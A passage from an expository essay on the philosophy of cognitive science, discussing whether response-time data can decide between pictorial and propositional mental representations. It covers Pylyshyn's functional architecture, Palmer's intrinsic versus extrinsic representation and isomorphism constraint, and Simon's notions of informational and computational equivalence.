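| A needs more steps | 12 steps × 30 ms = 360 ms | 8 steps × 30 ms = 240 ms |
| B needs more steps | 8 steps × 45 ms = 360 ms | 12 steps × 20 ms = 240 ms |

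If people take 360 ms for problem A and 240 ms for problem B, both theories fit. To reject the theory in the bottom row, a psychologist needs some reason to think that its steps don't take 45 ms in one problem and 20 ms in the other.

Buller argued that this reason has to come from the brain. Many philosophers accept token physicalism, the view that every mental state is a brain state but that the same kind of mental state can be a different kind of brain state on different occasions. If that is all we know, the same step could take different amounts of time on different occasions. Even if every step were the firing of one neuron, Buller noted, a firing lasts between 0.2 and 0.5 ms depending on the type of neuron. Ten of the fastest firings would take 2 ms and five of the slowest would take 2.5 ms, so the problem with more steps could take less time.

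Buller therefore thought that response times support a theory only if type physicalism is true, meaning that each kind of computational state corresponds to one kind of brain state. A problem that requires all the steps of another and some extra ones must then take longer. If the two problems use different steps, the theorist also has to say which brain states carry them out and how long those states last. The theorist could revise these assignments after seeing the data, but only by choosing a sequence that the brain could go through. Buller concluded that psychologists can't work out the mind's procedures without studying the brain, though Pylyshyn had hoped they could.

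This requirement is stricter than the comparison needs. A pocket calculator can take the same time for every addition even though other calculators add with different parts. Similarly, psychologists only need each basic operation to take about the same time whenever a person uses it, and several kinds of brain state could meet that condition if they were equally fast.

Psychologists can also test whether each operation takes a constant time without looking at the brain. Suppose that, after subtracting the time for seeing the problem and pressing the button, a task that uses operations P and Q once each takes 50 ms, and a task that uses P twice and Q once takes 80 ms. If the times are constant, P takes 30 ms and Q takes 20 ms, so a task with one P and three Qs should take 90 ms. If it takes 150 ms, either the times vary or the theory has the wrong operations. Buller is right that the assumption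 of constant times needs support, but some of it can come from behavior across many tasks.

### The same operations for every task

Pylyshyn called the mind's fixed basic operations and resources its functional architecture. A computer's processor can perform a limited set of operations, such as adding two numbers or copying one from place to place. Programs combine these operations in different ways but can't give the processor new ones. Pylyshyn proposed that human thinking also runs on a fixed set of operations, which a theory should specify once and then use for every task.

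Pylyshyn compared mental rules and representations to the adjustable numbers in an equation. They vary from one situation to the next, and a theorist who can adjust enough of them can fit almost anything. He therefore wanted theorists to attribute as much as possible to the architecture, and to look for the least powerful architecture that still allows everything people are observed to do.

For example, suppose a propositional theory explains mental rotation with an operation that changes a stored angle by 10 degrees in 20 ms. In a new experiment, people remember a ship's heading and then hear that the ship has turned 120 degrees. Updating the heading should take 12 steps, or 240 ms. If people need only 20 ms, the theorist might add an operation that changes an angle all at once. But that operation would also be available for letters, so the theorist would have to explain why people don't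 use it to turn a tilted R upright in one step. A picture theorist would face the same problem if their theory had a grid turn gradually in one experiment and instantly in another.

Anderson himself had used a limit like this when he explained the results on small images by ACT's restriction on active propositions. Peebles's model of rotation shows how hard it is to keep such limits fixed. Peebles halved the time for changing a stored shape, so by Pylyshyn's standard that time was a free parameter.

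A fixed architecture also affects how a theory should explain response times. Pylyshyn imagined two theories that predict the same times, one by putting numbers into an equation and the other by counting the operations the process performs. He thought any psychologist would prefer the theory that counts operations, and he was surely right. But Anderson's copies count operations too, such as the subtractions in the example with the L.

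### Beliefs, goals and imagined distances

Pylyshyn used cognitive penetrability to test which operations belong to the architecture. A process is cognitively penetrable if changes in a person's beliefs or goals alter it in a way that makes sense given those beliefs or goals. A penetrable process can't be part of the fixed architecture, because explaining it requires an account of what the person knows and wants.

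Pylyshyn illustrated this with color vision and travel. Red and yellow light look orange when mixed, whatever the viewer believes about color. But Pylyshyn would not have traveled to give his talk if someone had falsely persuaded him that the conference was canceled. Of the two, only color mixing could therefore belong to the architecture.

The test can rule out a process as basic, but passing it doesn't prove that a process is basic. Pylyshyn thought that the early stage of language processing, when people work out the grammatical structure of a sentence, is largely unaffected by beliefs, but he also thought there was good evidence that this stage builds explicit representations of that structure.

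Pylyshyn applied the test to image scanning and to the details of small images. He reported that the effect of distance on Kosslyn's scanning times can disappear when people imagine a situation in which they believe attention would switch instantly from one place to another. He concluded that people in the original experiments were reproducing what they believed would happen if they looked at a real scene. They know that it takes longer to look across a greater distance, so they take longer to respond.

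If Pylyshyn is right, the scanning times reflect what people know about looking rather than how an internal display works. This is a strong objection to treating a steady scanning rate as a fixed property of images. However, he has to assume that people can turn this knowledge into suitably delayed responses without noticing. The result also leaves the format open, because people who switch instantly from one part of an image to another could be reading the cells of an array directly, as a computer can.

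The test itself has a serious difficulty, because beliefs and goals can change which operations people use without changing the operations themselves. In the island map experiment, distance had no effect on people who only had to decide whether an object was on the map. The natural explanation is that these people didn't scan, not that scanning had become instantaneous. Similarly, people who imagine an instant switch of attention might drop one image and form another, without any change to the scanning operation.

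To establish that scanning itself is penetrable, a psychologist would have to show that people were still scanning when the effect of distance disappeared. Showing this requires a model that divides the task into separate operations, but the test was supposed to help psychologists choose such a model. This difficulty weakens Pylyshyn's conclusion about scanning, but imagery theorists also have to say when people will scan and when they will form a new image, and then keep to that account in later experiments.

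### Copying an architecture

A fixed architecture prevents a theorist from inventing a new process for each experiment, but Anderson's recipe doesn't require one. Suppose a picture architecture has basic operations T₁, T₂ and so on, such as turning a grid or shifting it to one side. A propositional theorist can use one mapping f for all of them and define each new operation as Tᵢ* = f ∘ Tᵢ ∘ f⁻¹. If the picture model performs T₁ and then T₂ on a state x, the copy performs T₁* and then T₂* on f(x):

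T₂*(T₁*(f(x))) = f(T₂(T₁(x)))

The inverse f⁻¹ again cancels the f before it. After the theorist translates each operation once, every procedure that runs on the picture architecture has a counterpart on the propositional one that takes the same number of steps and can take the same time. The translated operations are also unaffected by beliefs and goals if the original ones are. The propositional architecture therefore passes Pylyshyn's tests whenever the picture architecture does, provided that f covers all the states the picture architecture can produce.

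Pylyshyn could reply that the translated operations aren't really basic. In a footnote, he considers a system that imitates another system's architecture and runs procedures on the imitation. Strong equivalence then holds only for the imitated system. If the propositional model has to redraw a picture, rotate it and describe it again, its real architecture consists of the operations that redraw, rotate and describe. Those operations should appear in other tasks with the same processing demands. If they don't, that counts against the propositional model.

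The reply is effective against clumsy copies of this kind, but less so when the translated operation is simple. Turning a grid by 90 degrees becomes subtracting 90 from an angle, and the response times don't show that the subtraction is any less basic than the turn. One theorist may treat an operation as a single step while another breaks it into several, so part of their disagreement is about the size of the basic operations.

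Pylyshyn and Jerry Fodor developed another argument that bears more directly on format. People who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary and Fred went to the store" can also infer it from "John and Mary went to the store". We would expect this if thoughts have separable parts and a single rule applies to both sentences. A system that stores each thought without such parts could have one ability without the other, so we would need another explanation for why people who have one also have the other. A copy of the structured system that codes every sentence as a long number would show the same pattern, but only because its builder had translated the rule from the original. This is a good reason to prefer structured thoughts to unstructured ones in reasoning. It doesn't extend easily to images, because arrays have parts too.

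Independent constraints therefore reduce the indeterminacy and move it to the choice of architecture. Theorists must choose one architecture for all tasks, and most theories that psychologists held in the 1970s could fail that requirement. For those theories, Pylyshyn was right that the problem is the ordinary one of finding better evidence. But a complete copy of a successful architecture would pass every behavioral test that the original passes, which is more than the usual gap between theory and data.

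The constraints were also weaker in practice than in principle, because nobody had identified the architecture. In 1988, Pylyshyn admitted that very little was known about the architecture of reasoning and other central processes, and that almost every proposal had failed under scrutiny. The few proposals he still found interesting included limits on working memory and Allen Newell's idea that thinking repeats a cycle of recognizing a situation and acting on it. Neither favors pictures or propositions. A limited memory, for example, could hold a few of either.

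## Palmer's account of what makes representations differ in kind

Anderson and Pylyshyn argued mostly about two formats, pictures and propositions, and about how anyone could tell which one the mind uses. Stephen Palmer, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked what makes formats differ in kind. He answered that some media have the same built-in structure as the things they represent, while others need rules to impose that structure.

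Palmer developed this account in *Fundamental Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, a long book chapter published in 1978, the same year as Anderson's article. He had started working on the problem independently. In a 1975 paper that does not cite Anderson, he described a difficulty much like the one Anderson later turned into a proof.

### Six questions in place of one

In the earlier paper, *The Nature of Perceptual Representation* (1975), Palmer complained that each side in the imagery dispute tended to compare a reasonable version of its own theory with an unreasonable version of the other. This was easy to do because "analog", a common label for picture-like formats, and "propositional" each covered many theories. He split the dispute into six questions about stored information: whether it is raw or interpreted, complete or partial, and implicit or explicit, and whether it describes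 things as wholes or as collections of parts, in quantities or in categories, and in absolute or relative terms. A theory can treat representations as photograph-like on some of these questions and sentence-like on others.

People's memories are partial, for example. Palmer informally tested people who had worked in the same building for at least two years, and they could not tell an accurate drawing of it from three others with different proportions and numbers of windows per floor. The drawing they liked best was the least accurate. He suggested that people remember only what they need to distinguish a building from its neighbors. This counts against the idea that memory is a complete mental photograph, but a picture can also be incomplete, as Anderson's chessboard was.

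Palmer also separated a figure's parameters, such as its size, color and orientation, from its structure, the way its elements form groups. Mental rotation changes only the orientation, so he thought the rotation experiments could not show that images are analog in every respect. In his own experiments, people imagined sliding one part of a figure onto another to make a whole. They took about 2 seconds when the parts were natural units and about 5 seconds when the parts cut across such units, even when the part they moved was almost the same. Sliding alone can't explain the difference, so Palmer concluded that people also had to regroup the lines. A picture theory could account for this by adding another process.

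A format that stores categories can closely resemble one that stores quantities. Palmer imagined showing people a color between red and orange that they would call red, and later asking them to recognize it. If they had stored its position on a continuous scale, their mistakes should cluster around the color they saw. If they had stored only the category "red", their mistakes should spread evenly over the reds or cluster around a typical red. But he pointed out that a system with many small categories would behave like a continuous scale. The experiment could therefore show how finely people store colors, but not whether they store them as quantities or as many small categories.

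Palmer came closest to Anderson's problem in discussing explicit and implicit information. Suppose someone says that plant A is taller than plant C. They may have stored this fact and looked it up, or they may have stored only that A is taller than B and B is taller than C, and worked out the rest when asked. Palmer wrote that researchers could not readily tell which had happened, because it was hard to separate the stored structure from the process that used it. He still hoped researchers could draw conclusions about particular tasks by analyzing what each task required and which strategies people might use. Anderson's later claim was stronger, because his method was meant to supply a matching process for any suitable structure.

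### A propositional system with an analog bottom layer

Palmer thought representations were strongly analog just after light reaches the eye and strongly propositional by the time someone has drawn conclusions from what they see. For example, a person might first register a blue rectangular region, then recognize a car, then recognize a friend's car in the driveway and infer that the friend has come to visit. Palmer was willing to call the representations at all these stages perceptual, and he suspected that some of the dispute came from people applying the term to different stages. Most of the argument was about the middle stages, where he thought neither a purely analog nor a purely propositional representation made much sense.

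He proposed a network with several levels for these stages. His example was a triangle on top of a rectangle. The top level represents the whole figure, the next the two shapes, the next their lines, and the lowest the individual points. The line where the shapes meet belongs to both. Each unit also has overall properties, such as size and orientation, so the system can recognize it without first analyzing its parts. Palmer cited experiments in which people found natural parts of a figure, such as the triangle, faster and more accurately than sets of lines taken from both shapes.

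The network could also store the same information in more than one way. For a face, it would record the orientation of the face and of each eye relative to the ground, and the 90-degree angles between the eyes and the face. If the face tilts to 45 degrees, the system can calculate that the eyes should be at 135 and −45 degrees. The angles between the parts stay the same, so the system can in principle recognize a face at any tilt. It can also use the orientations relative to the ground as evidence that an upright oval is a face, which could explain why people find familiar things harder to recognize in unusual positions.

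Palmer said that his system combined analog and propositional representation in one formalism, but also that its format was propositional. Its lowest level counted as analog because its points corresponded to the points of the stimulus. By that standard, Anderson's list of nine statements about the cells of a 3×3 grid would be analog too, since it has one statement for each cell. This kind of correspondence is therefore not enough to distinguish the two formats. Palmer's 1978 chapter offered a stricter test.

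### Two worlds and the mapping between them

In *Dimensions of Representation*, Bobrow (1975) had already proposed that a representation results from selectively mapping aspects of the world at a given moment into a state of knowledge. He observed that two formats that look very different often differ in only a few significant features.

Dirlich, Freksa and Furbach, in *A Central Problem in Representing Human Knowledge in Artificial Systems*, summarize the version in Palmer's chapter. A representational system consists of two worlds, each containing objects and relations among them, and a correspondence between the worlds that preserves at least some of the relations. A description of such a system must specify five things, which the table lists for two ways of recording the heights of three plants, A (10 cm), B (7 cm) and C (4 cm).

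| What to specify | Lines | Arrows |
|---|---|---|
| The represented world | The three plants | The three plants |
| The representing world | Three lines on paper | Three dots with arrows between them |
| Which aspects of the represented world the system models | Which plants are taller than which | Which plants are taller than which |
| Which aspects of the representing world do the modeling | Which lines are longer than which | Which dots have arrows to which |
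| The correspondence | Each plant has a line, and a taller plant has a longer line | Each plant has a dot, and an arrow runs from a taller plant to a shorter one |

The third and fourth items are easy to overlook. The paper, the thickness of the lines and the positions of the dots are part of the representing worlds, but they represent nothing in these two systems. A drawing with lines of 5, 3.5 and 2 cm therefore represents the same thing as one with lines of 9, 8 and 1 cm, because their lengths are in the same order. If the exact lengths also counted, only the first drawing would be right, since it shows the plants at half their height. It would also show that A exceeds B by as much as B exceeds C, which the arrows do not show.

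Two representations can therefore be equivalent in a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, which Simon called informational equivalence, they need only preserve the same relations, and so hold the same information. The lines and arrows in the table are equivalent in this sense. In the stronger sense, they must also preserve those relations in the same way. Drawings of the plants at half and at a quarter of their height are equivalent in this stronger sense because both represent height by length, but a line drawing and a set of arrows are not.

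Anderson's condition and Hayes-Roth's objection that rival theories may hold different information both concern only the weaker kind. Palmer's main distinction applies to formats that meet Anderson's condition but still seem to differ in kind.

### Lines, arrows and impossible heights

If the line for A is longer than the line for B, and the line for B is longer than the line for C, then A's line is also longer than C's, and nobody has to add or check this fact. A's line also cannot be both longer and shorter than B's. The same two constraints apply to height, so the lines satisfy them simply by having lengths.

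Arrows allow much more, because someone can draw an arrow from A to B and another from B to C but leave out the one from A to C. They can also draw the third arrow backward, from C to A, which would mean that A is taller than B, B is taller than C, and C is taller than A. Three dots allow six possible arrows, two for each pair, and each arrow can be present or absent. This makes 64 possible diagrams, but three plants of different heights can come in only six orders. The other 58 diagrams are incomplete or describe something impossible.

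Two rules exclude the incorrect diagrams. The first requires exactly one arrow between each pair of dots, which leaves eight diagrams. The second requires that if arrows run from one dot to a second and from the second to a third, an arrow also runs from the first to the third. This excludes the two diagrams in which the arrows form a circle and leaves the six correct ones. The finished diagrams don't show whether such rules constrained the drawing, because a careful person could happen to draw only correct ones without them.

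According to Dirlich and colleagues, Palmer calls a representation intrinsic if the representing relation has the same inherent constraints as the relation it represents. He calls it extrinsic if the inherent structure of the representing relation is arbitrary and that of the represented relation is not. Representing height by length is intrinsic, and representing it by arrows is extrinsic. Palmer argued that the two sides of the imagery dispute differ in the same way, since analog representations are intrinsic and propositional ones are extrinsic. The statement TALLER(A, B) is like an arrow because the notation also allows TALLER(B, A), and only a rule prevents a mind from storing both.

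This definition does not require an analog representation to be continuous or to look like what it represents, though people often associate both properties with the term. Stacks of 10, 7 and 4 blocks change only in whole blocks, but they obey the constraints on height as strictly as lines do. Three weights could also represent the heights, because "heavier than" has the same constraints as "taller than".

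The definition applies to one relation at a time, so most representations will be mixed. In the line system, length represents height intrinsically, but the labels matching lines to plants are as arbitrary as words. An intrinsic medium can also be unsuitable for some relations. In rock, paper, scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. Arrows can show this easily, but the lengths of three lines can't, because if one line is longer than a second and the second is longer than a third, the third can't be longer than the first.

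### Rules that imitate a medium

A propositional theorist can build both rules into the arrow system's process for adding arrows. The next table compares three systems on three tasks, assuming that all the plants differ in height and that each system stores all its information in a single drawing or diagram.

| Task | Lines | Arrows without rules | Arrows with both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn that A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then compare A and C | "A is taller" | No answer | "A is taller" |
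| Learn that A is taller than B and A is taller than C, then compare B and C | An answer, depending on the lengths drawn | No answer | An answer, depending on the arrow added |
| Learn that A is taller than B, B is taller than C and C is taller than A | Can't store all three | Stores all three | Can't store all three |

If people behave like the line system, an experimenter can reject the arrow system that has no rules, but not the one with rules. The arrow system with rules gives the same answers as the line system, and Anderson's recipe would let it match the response times too. These results would show that something keeps the heights in order, but not whether it is the medium or a rule.

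Mistakes can provide some evidence against an intrinsic medium. If someone firmly believed at one moment that A was taller than B, B taller than C and C taller than A, they could not be reading all three beliefs from one set of lines. But experimenters usually ask about one pair at a time. A person who forms a fresh and slightly inaccurate image for each question could give circular answers, especially if the plants were nearly the same height. The imagery theorist could then still claim that people represent height with lines, and attribute the circular answers to inaccuracies in the separate images.

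Consistent answers are weaker evidence for an intrinsic medium, because a rule that never failed would also produce them. Experimenters could look for a way to make the constraint disappear, as Pylyshyn did when he asked whether people's beliefs affected how they scanned an image. People can learn that paper beats rock, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, so some of their knowledge is in a format that allows circles. But this doesn't show that they use the same format for height. If they couldn't avoid putting heights in order, either the medium or a rule they can't switch off could be the reason.

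People's willingness to say "I don't know" seems more promising. In the second task, someone who draws lines has to make B longer or shorter than C, although nobody has told them which is taller. A person who thinks with lines might feel sure of an answer they had no reason to give, while someone who stores statements can leave the question open. If people regularly invented an order and later defended it, that would fit an intrinsic medium well. But each side could still adapt its theory. The arrow system in the table produces an order because its first rule requires an arrow for every pair. A line system could avoid producing one by attaching the label "uncertain" to a line, as Anderson did with his picture of a lamp.

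As long as theorists may add any rule, behavior alone therefore can't establish that a constraint is intrinsic, though it can show that a particular medium doesn't provide the constraint without an added rule.

### When a rule becomes part of the medium

The distinction also depends on the level at which a system is described. Suppose a computer stores a 100×100 grid row by row in a single sequence of memory locations. The cell to the right of a given cell is one location later, while the cell below it is 100 locations later. A rule for calculating locations makes the given cell and the cell below it neighbors, since nothing about the sequence itself does.

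In a programming language that provides arrays, the grid is intrinsic because the language defines which cells are neighbors, and the program needs no further rules to maintain those relations. The same relations depend on arithmetic in the computer's memory, so the grid is extrinsic at that level. The computer comparison that imagery theorists liked to use leaves it unclear which level they meant.

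Pylyshyn's idea of a functional architecture offers a way to tell intrinsic constraints from extrinsic ones. A constraint would count as intrinsic if the mind's fixed architecture enforces it, and as extrinsic if the mind has to store a rule and apply it. This makes Palmer's distinction more precise but harder to test, because a psychologist has to identify the architecture before deciding which constraints are intrinsic. If the architecture automatically completed every set of arrows, the arrow system would be intrinsic by this standard, even though a diagram of it would look the same.

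### What the distinction explains

Palmer's distinction is still useful because it shows what a propositional theorist has to add to copy a picture theory. Supporters of the arrow system have to assume that people have a separate rule against representing A as taller than B, B as taller than C, and C as taller than A, because arrows allow this and line lengths do not. That assumption may be true, but it needs support beyond the result it explains. Kosslyn and colleagues were asking for such support when they complained about contrived propositional models.

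The advantage depends on what other relations the mind has to represent. Propositional theorists could use one general rule for all relations that run in one direction, such as taller, older, heavier and later. An imagery theorist would have to explain how a length comes to stand for age or weight. If the mind deals with many relations, a theory with one flexible medium and a few rules could need fewer assumptions than a theory with several special media.

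The two systems would also break down differently if changed internally. If someone removed the second rule from the arrow system, its dots and arrows would remain, but it could then store impossible heights. The line system could not fail this way, because lengths always have an order. This difference is real even if no ordinary experiment exposes it, though whether two models that match in every step count as rival theories is a separate question.

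Translating from one kind of format to the other can also be hard. Dirlich and colleagues illustrated this with a puzzle from a nonverbal intelligence test. The puzzle is a three-by-three grid of fields with the last one missing, and each of the other eight contains a black square. People can often find the missing piece by looking, or by trying paper pieces in the gap. A propositional solution can describe each field's row and column as x and y, and the black square's row and column inside that field as x′ and y′. In all eight complete fields, x′ = x and y′ = y, so the black square in the missing field must be in the third row and third column inside that field.

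The propositional solution is short, but it requires first noticing that the square's position within the field matters and that it matches the field's position in the pattern. Dirlich and colleagues thought that finding this description could take more intelligence than solving the puzzle another way. They considered early image processing and reasoning with symbols relatively well understood, but the step from an intrinsic to an extrinsic representation poorly understood. In Anderson's copies, the encoding E* performs this step.

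The difficulty doesn't mean that people solve the puzzle with pictures. A list of every cell's color in the pattern is propositional and takes no insight to produce, but people need insight to choose a few propositions that make the answer easy to find. A person who stored a picture would also have to notice where the squares were before using the pattern.

### Were the disagreements fundamental?

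David Rumelhart and Donald Norman, whose research group had published some of Palmer's earlier work, reviewed theories of representation in 1983 and concluded that the major controversies did not reflect fundamental disagreements.

Dirlich and colleagues also described a growing belief that "analog" and "propositional" representations were two appearances of one underlying format. They compared this to light, which can appear as waves or particles. They wanted psychologists to find out when knowledge appears in each form, and computer scientists to describe how one form turns into the other.

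The comparison with light assumes that researchers can tell which form they are seeing. Physicists have experiments in which light forms bands, as waves do, and others in which it arrives in separate units. If Anderson was right, reaction times and answers can't distinguish pictures from propositions in this way. Psychologists could still pursue the more modest project of asking when people's behavior is easier to explain with one or the other.

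Rumelhart and Norman's verdict fits much of the 1970s dispute, since Anderson's defense of pictures relied on labels and Palmer's propositional network had a layer of points at the bottom. The two sides may have disagreed less than they supposed, but they were still arguing about a real difference. A mind whose medium keeps heights in order works differently from one that has to apply a rule to do so, and Palmer's chapter gave both sides a clearer way to describe that difference.

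### Color experience up to isomorphism

Palmer returned to the limits of behavioral evidence in 1999, this time for conscious experience. People have long wondered whether someone else might see green where they see red, yet use color words the same way. Palmer examined which rearrangements of a person's color experiences could not be detected from behavior.

Some rearrangements of color experience could be detected by asking people to describe what they see. Orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow, while one particular red looks pure. A person whose experiences of these two colors were swapped would describe that red as a mixture and orange as pure. Palmer concluded that simply reversing the experience of a rainbow would be detectable for similar reasons. Three other rearrangements might go unnoticed, depending on how much certain color categories matter.

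He generalized this into what he called the isomorphism constraint. Two sets of experiences are isomorphic if each experience in one has a counterpart in the other and the relations among experiences are the same in both sets. Behavior can reveal a difference between two people's color experiences only if the relations among those experiences differ. If orange lies between red and yellow for both people, and all the other relations are also the same, they will sort, match and name colors in the same way, whatever each color is like for them.

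Palmer's reasoning resembles Anderson's. In both, a one-to-one mapping preserves everything that affects responses, so researchers can't infer from responses what the mapping changes. But Anderson also had to construct new processes for his copy, whereas Palmer only had to assume that people's responses depend on how their experiences are related. The arguments also concern different kinds of hidden difference. A researcher who could see inside a person's mind might find an array or a list, but not what red looks like to that person.

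For this reason Palmer was more pessimistic about experience than Anderson was about format. He thought the best hope was to change something in a person's biology and compare that person's experience before and after. Someone whose experiences of red and green were swapped overnight could presumably notice the change by remembering how things had looked, if the intervention did not alter those memories. Palmer still thought objective knowledge of another person's experience was impossible.

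Several philosophers and psychologists replied to Palmer in the same journal. Lockhead and Huettel (1999), in *Isomorphisms and subjective colors*, argued that the barrier he described applies to all knowledge and becomes less distinct as theories improve. They compared the colors people see in pigments with the illusory colors that flickering bars produce. People agreed about the relations among the illusory colors as closely as they did for the pigments, which Lockhead and Huettel took as evidence that people with similar bodies have isomorphic experiences. Palmer's constraint allows for that result, since two people could agree on every relation and still have different experiences.

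Some other replies concerned functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states. Van Gulick (1999), in *Out of sight but not out of mind*, found the constraint plausible and thought it posed no problem for functionalists, who already argue for such limits. He added that the nature of a color experience also depends on relations outside the range of colors. If these include the feeling of warmth that some people get from red, for example, an experimenter can compare more relations and would miss fewer rearrangements. Viger objected that the brain actively produces experience through processes that science can investigate. He thought this left no room for differences that the relations among experiences do not capture.

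Harrison (1999), in *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*, went further and denied that two different sets of experiences could have all the same relations. He argued that such a case is logically impossible because nobody can coherently specify one. Even if this argument works for colors, it doesn't work against Palmer's earlier distinction, because anyone can specify a set of lines and a set of arrows that put the same three plants in the same order, and can point to the rules that only the arrows need.

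## Whether response times and limited resources break the equivalence

Palmer's lines and arrows can record the same order of heights, but a person might need longer to read that order from one than from the other. Anderson claimed that his copies match response times as well as responses. The algebra doesn't guarantee this, because translating between formats takes time, so a copy could give all the right answers but take longer than the original.

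### The time a translation takes

Under Anderson's formula, the copy must translate its state before and after each transformation, which the original doesn't have to do. Anderson therefore had to assume that the copy could run the original transformation faster than the original does, and translate quickly enough to fit all the steps into the same time.

In a made-up example, a picture model rotates a grid in 100 ms and shifts it sideways in 20 ms. A model that mimics it using a different format needs 40 ms to translate into the picture format and back.

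| Operation | Original | Copy on equally fast hardware | Speed-up the copy needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the grid | 100 ms | 140 ms | 1.4 times |
| Shift the grid | 20 ms | 60 ms | 3 times |

Hardware three times as fast would finish the shift on time, but it would finish the turn in about 47 ms, and the copy would have to wait 53 ms before its next step. The proof allows waiting, so a copy on fast enough hardware can always keep pace. But a theorist who proposes this has to explain why the mind would wait, and such waiting fits badly with Anderson's own assumption that the mind works about as efficiently as it can.

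Anderson defended his argument by saying that nobody knew enough about the brain to rule out the speeds he needed. That is reasonable if the copy has to run three times as fast, but not if there is no limit on how fast it must run. The shortest neural firing that Buller cited lasts 0.2 ms, so at most 100 of them can follow one another in 20 ms. Many neurons working together might redraw a grid in that time, but they could not search through every possible 100×100 grid, as Anderson's general method for building the mapping might require.

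Memory is another limit. A copy that follows the formula literally must store the redrawn picture, which takes 10,000 cells for a 100×100 grid. A mind that holds the picture in such a workspace and rotates it there is using a pictorial representation during that step, however fast the step is. Someone who thinks the mind is entirely propositional therefore needs a transformation that works directly on the propositions.

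### Direct transformations

Anderson thought such transformations were usually available, so extra speed would seldom be needed in practice. The example of the rotated letters supports him, since the list of line segments needs only five new numbers at each step. On a machine that handles one number or cell at a time, the propositional copy would finish first and have to wait for the picture model.

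Other operations favor the grid. Suppose someone imagines one line drawing on top of another and looks for places where lines cross. With two grids, a process can check each cell to see whether both drawings fill it, and if it checks all the cells at once, the time doesn't depend on the number of lines. With two lists, a direct process has to compare every line in one list with every line in the other. Five lines in each drawing require 25 comparisons, and 50 lines in each require 2,500. If the comparisons run one at a time and take 1 ms each, the total time rises from 25 ms to 2.5 seconds.

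A propositional theorist could also assume that the mind makes all these comparisons at once. That takes one processor for each pair of lines, while the grid takes one for each cell. For a 100×100 grid, the list needs fewer processors if each drawing has fewer than 100 lines, and more if each has over 100. Which model is more efficient therefore depends on the drawings and on how much the mind can do at once.

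No fast direct route is known for adding numbers stored as prime factors. Any whole number above 1 can be stored this way, such as 12 as 2, 2, 3 and 18 as 2, 3, 3. Multiplying the two numbers only requires combining their lists. But their sum, 30, has the factors 2, 3 and 5, and there is no easy way to find these from the original lists. The usual method is to convert the lists back to 12 and 18, add them, and factor the result, which is Anderson's roundabout recipe. Nobody knows a quick way to factor very large numbers on an ordinary computer.

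Presumably nobody stores numbers in their head this way. The example shows only that two formats can hold the same information but differ in how fast their operations run. Anderson found direct transformations for the examples he tried, which is good evidence about those examples, but it doesn't extend to every pair of formats his proof covers.

### The same information with different amounts of work

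Simon's informational equivalence requires only that each representation can be constructed from the other without loss. In *On the Forms of Mental Representation*, he also defined computational equivalence, which requires that a system can draw the same inferences from each representation with about the same amount of computation. Ordinary numerals and lists of prime factors are informationally equivalent but not computationally equivalent.

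Simon illustrated a difference in information with the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube in which either of two square faces can look nearer. Someone who stores the cube with one face labeled "front" can reconstruct the drawing. But the drawing doesn't show which face they labeled, so the two representations are not informationally equivalent.

Simon held that specifying a format means specifying both how data are organized and which operations on them are fast. In one of his examples, a computer stores a symbol at address 17, the number 25 at address 18, and another symbol at address 25. An operation that finds the next item reads the 25 and jumps to that address, so the two symbols are adjacent on a list but not in memory.

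On this definition, the speed-ups that let Anderson's copy match the original's response times can also change the copy's format. If a list could return the 60th cell of the 80th row, and every other cell, as quickly as an array does, Simon would have little reason to deny that it was an array. Anderson wanted to hold the format fixed while changing the speeds of its operations, and Simon's definition doesn't fully allow this.

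Simon also gave a looser definition for comparing systems built from different hardware, which counts two representations as computationally equivalent if one takes a fixed multiple of the other's time on every task. For example, the IBM 709 and 7090 computers had essentially the same operations, but the 7090 ran them much faster. This definition limits Anderson's defense from ignorance, because not knowing how fast the brain runs leaves only one unknown multiple for all tasks. The copy in the table needs a multiple of 1.4 for turning and 3 for shifting, so it fails even the looser definition unless it waits. Psychologists can therefore test the pattern of times across tasks even if they can't measure the speed of the hardware.

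Simon thought researchers could also learn from which tasks people can do at all. He described a rectangle ABCD to people, with AB twice as long as BC, and had them imagine the diagonal AC. They then imagined a line from B to F, the midpoint of the bottom side, CD. This line crosses AC at H, and they marked its midpoint J. Most could say that JH is shorter than HF, but fewer than half could say that HF is exactly twice as long as JH.

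A system that solved equations from the coordinates would get the ratio right, and so would one that measured a sharp picture. The errors are therefore evidence of a limit on what people can hold in mind or work out, which either format could have. Simon concluded that an image contains so little information that a network of labeled associations could store it. He allowed that inferring where lines cross, or comparing their lengths, might need an additional visual system.

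He also cited George Baylor's program, which simulates imagining painted blocks. In a typical problem, a three-inch cube has one red face and two blue ones, which are opposite each other and next to the red. The task is to work out how many blocks would have one red side and one blue side if the cube were cut into one-inch cubes. The answer is six. On somewhat harder problems, the program made errors similar to people's, although it used associations rather than an array. Shared errors are better evidence than shared right answers, since any format with enough information could produce the latter. But a picture model with a small enough workspace might fail on the same problems.

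### The map and the chart on three devices

Anderson argued that which format is easier to use depends on the device. Made-up speeds for Kosslyn and Pomerantz's map and distance chart show how much it depends on the device. Suppose it takes 2 seconds to lay a ruler across the map and 4 seconds to measure each leg of a two-leg flight with a marked string.

The table compares three people who differ only in how fast they use the chart. Checking whether three cities lie on a line takes three look-ups and an addition, to see whether two of the distances add up to the third. Finding the length of the flight takes two look-ups and an addition.

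| Speed with the chart | Line, by chart | Line, by map | Flight, by chart | Flight, by map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up 1 s, addition 3 s | 6 s | 2 s | 5 s | 8 s |
| Look-up 0.1 s, addition 0.1 s | 0.4 s | 2 s | 0.3 s | 8 s |
| Look-up 1 s, addition 20 s | 23 s | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |

Kosslyn and Pomerantz preferred the map for the line and the chart for the flight, but this choice is right only for the person in the top row. The person in the middle row should use the chart for both problems, and the person in the bottom row should use the map for both. Anderson was right that neither format is more efficient in every case.

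Yet however fast the person looks things up or adds, checking the line with these chart procedures always takes longer than finding the length of the flight, because it requires all the same steps and one more look-up. If someone reliably checks the line faster, an experimenter can reject this way of using a chart without knowing those speeds. Anderson could still propose another procedure, such as one that adds every flight twice to be safe, but he could no longer appeal to the unknown speed of the hardware.

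### Two items, one at a time or together

Psychologists had a similar problem in deciding whether people process several items one after another or all at once. Anderson cited 1974 work by the psychologist James Townsend and suggested that data might be unable to settle this question, as with pictures and propositions. The question has since proved more tractable than he suggested.

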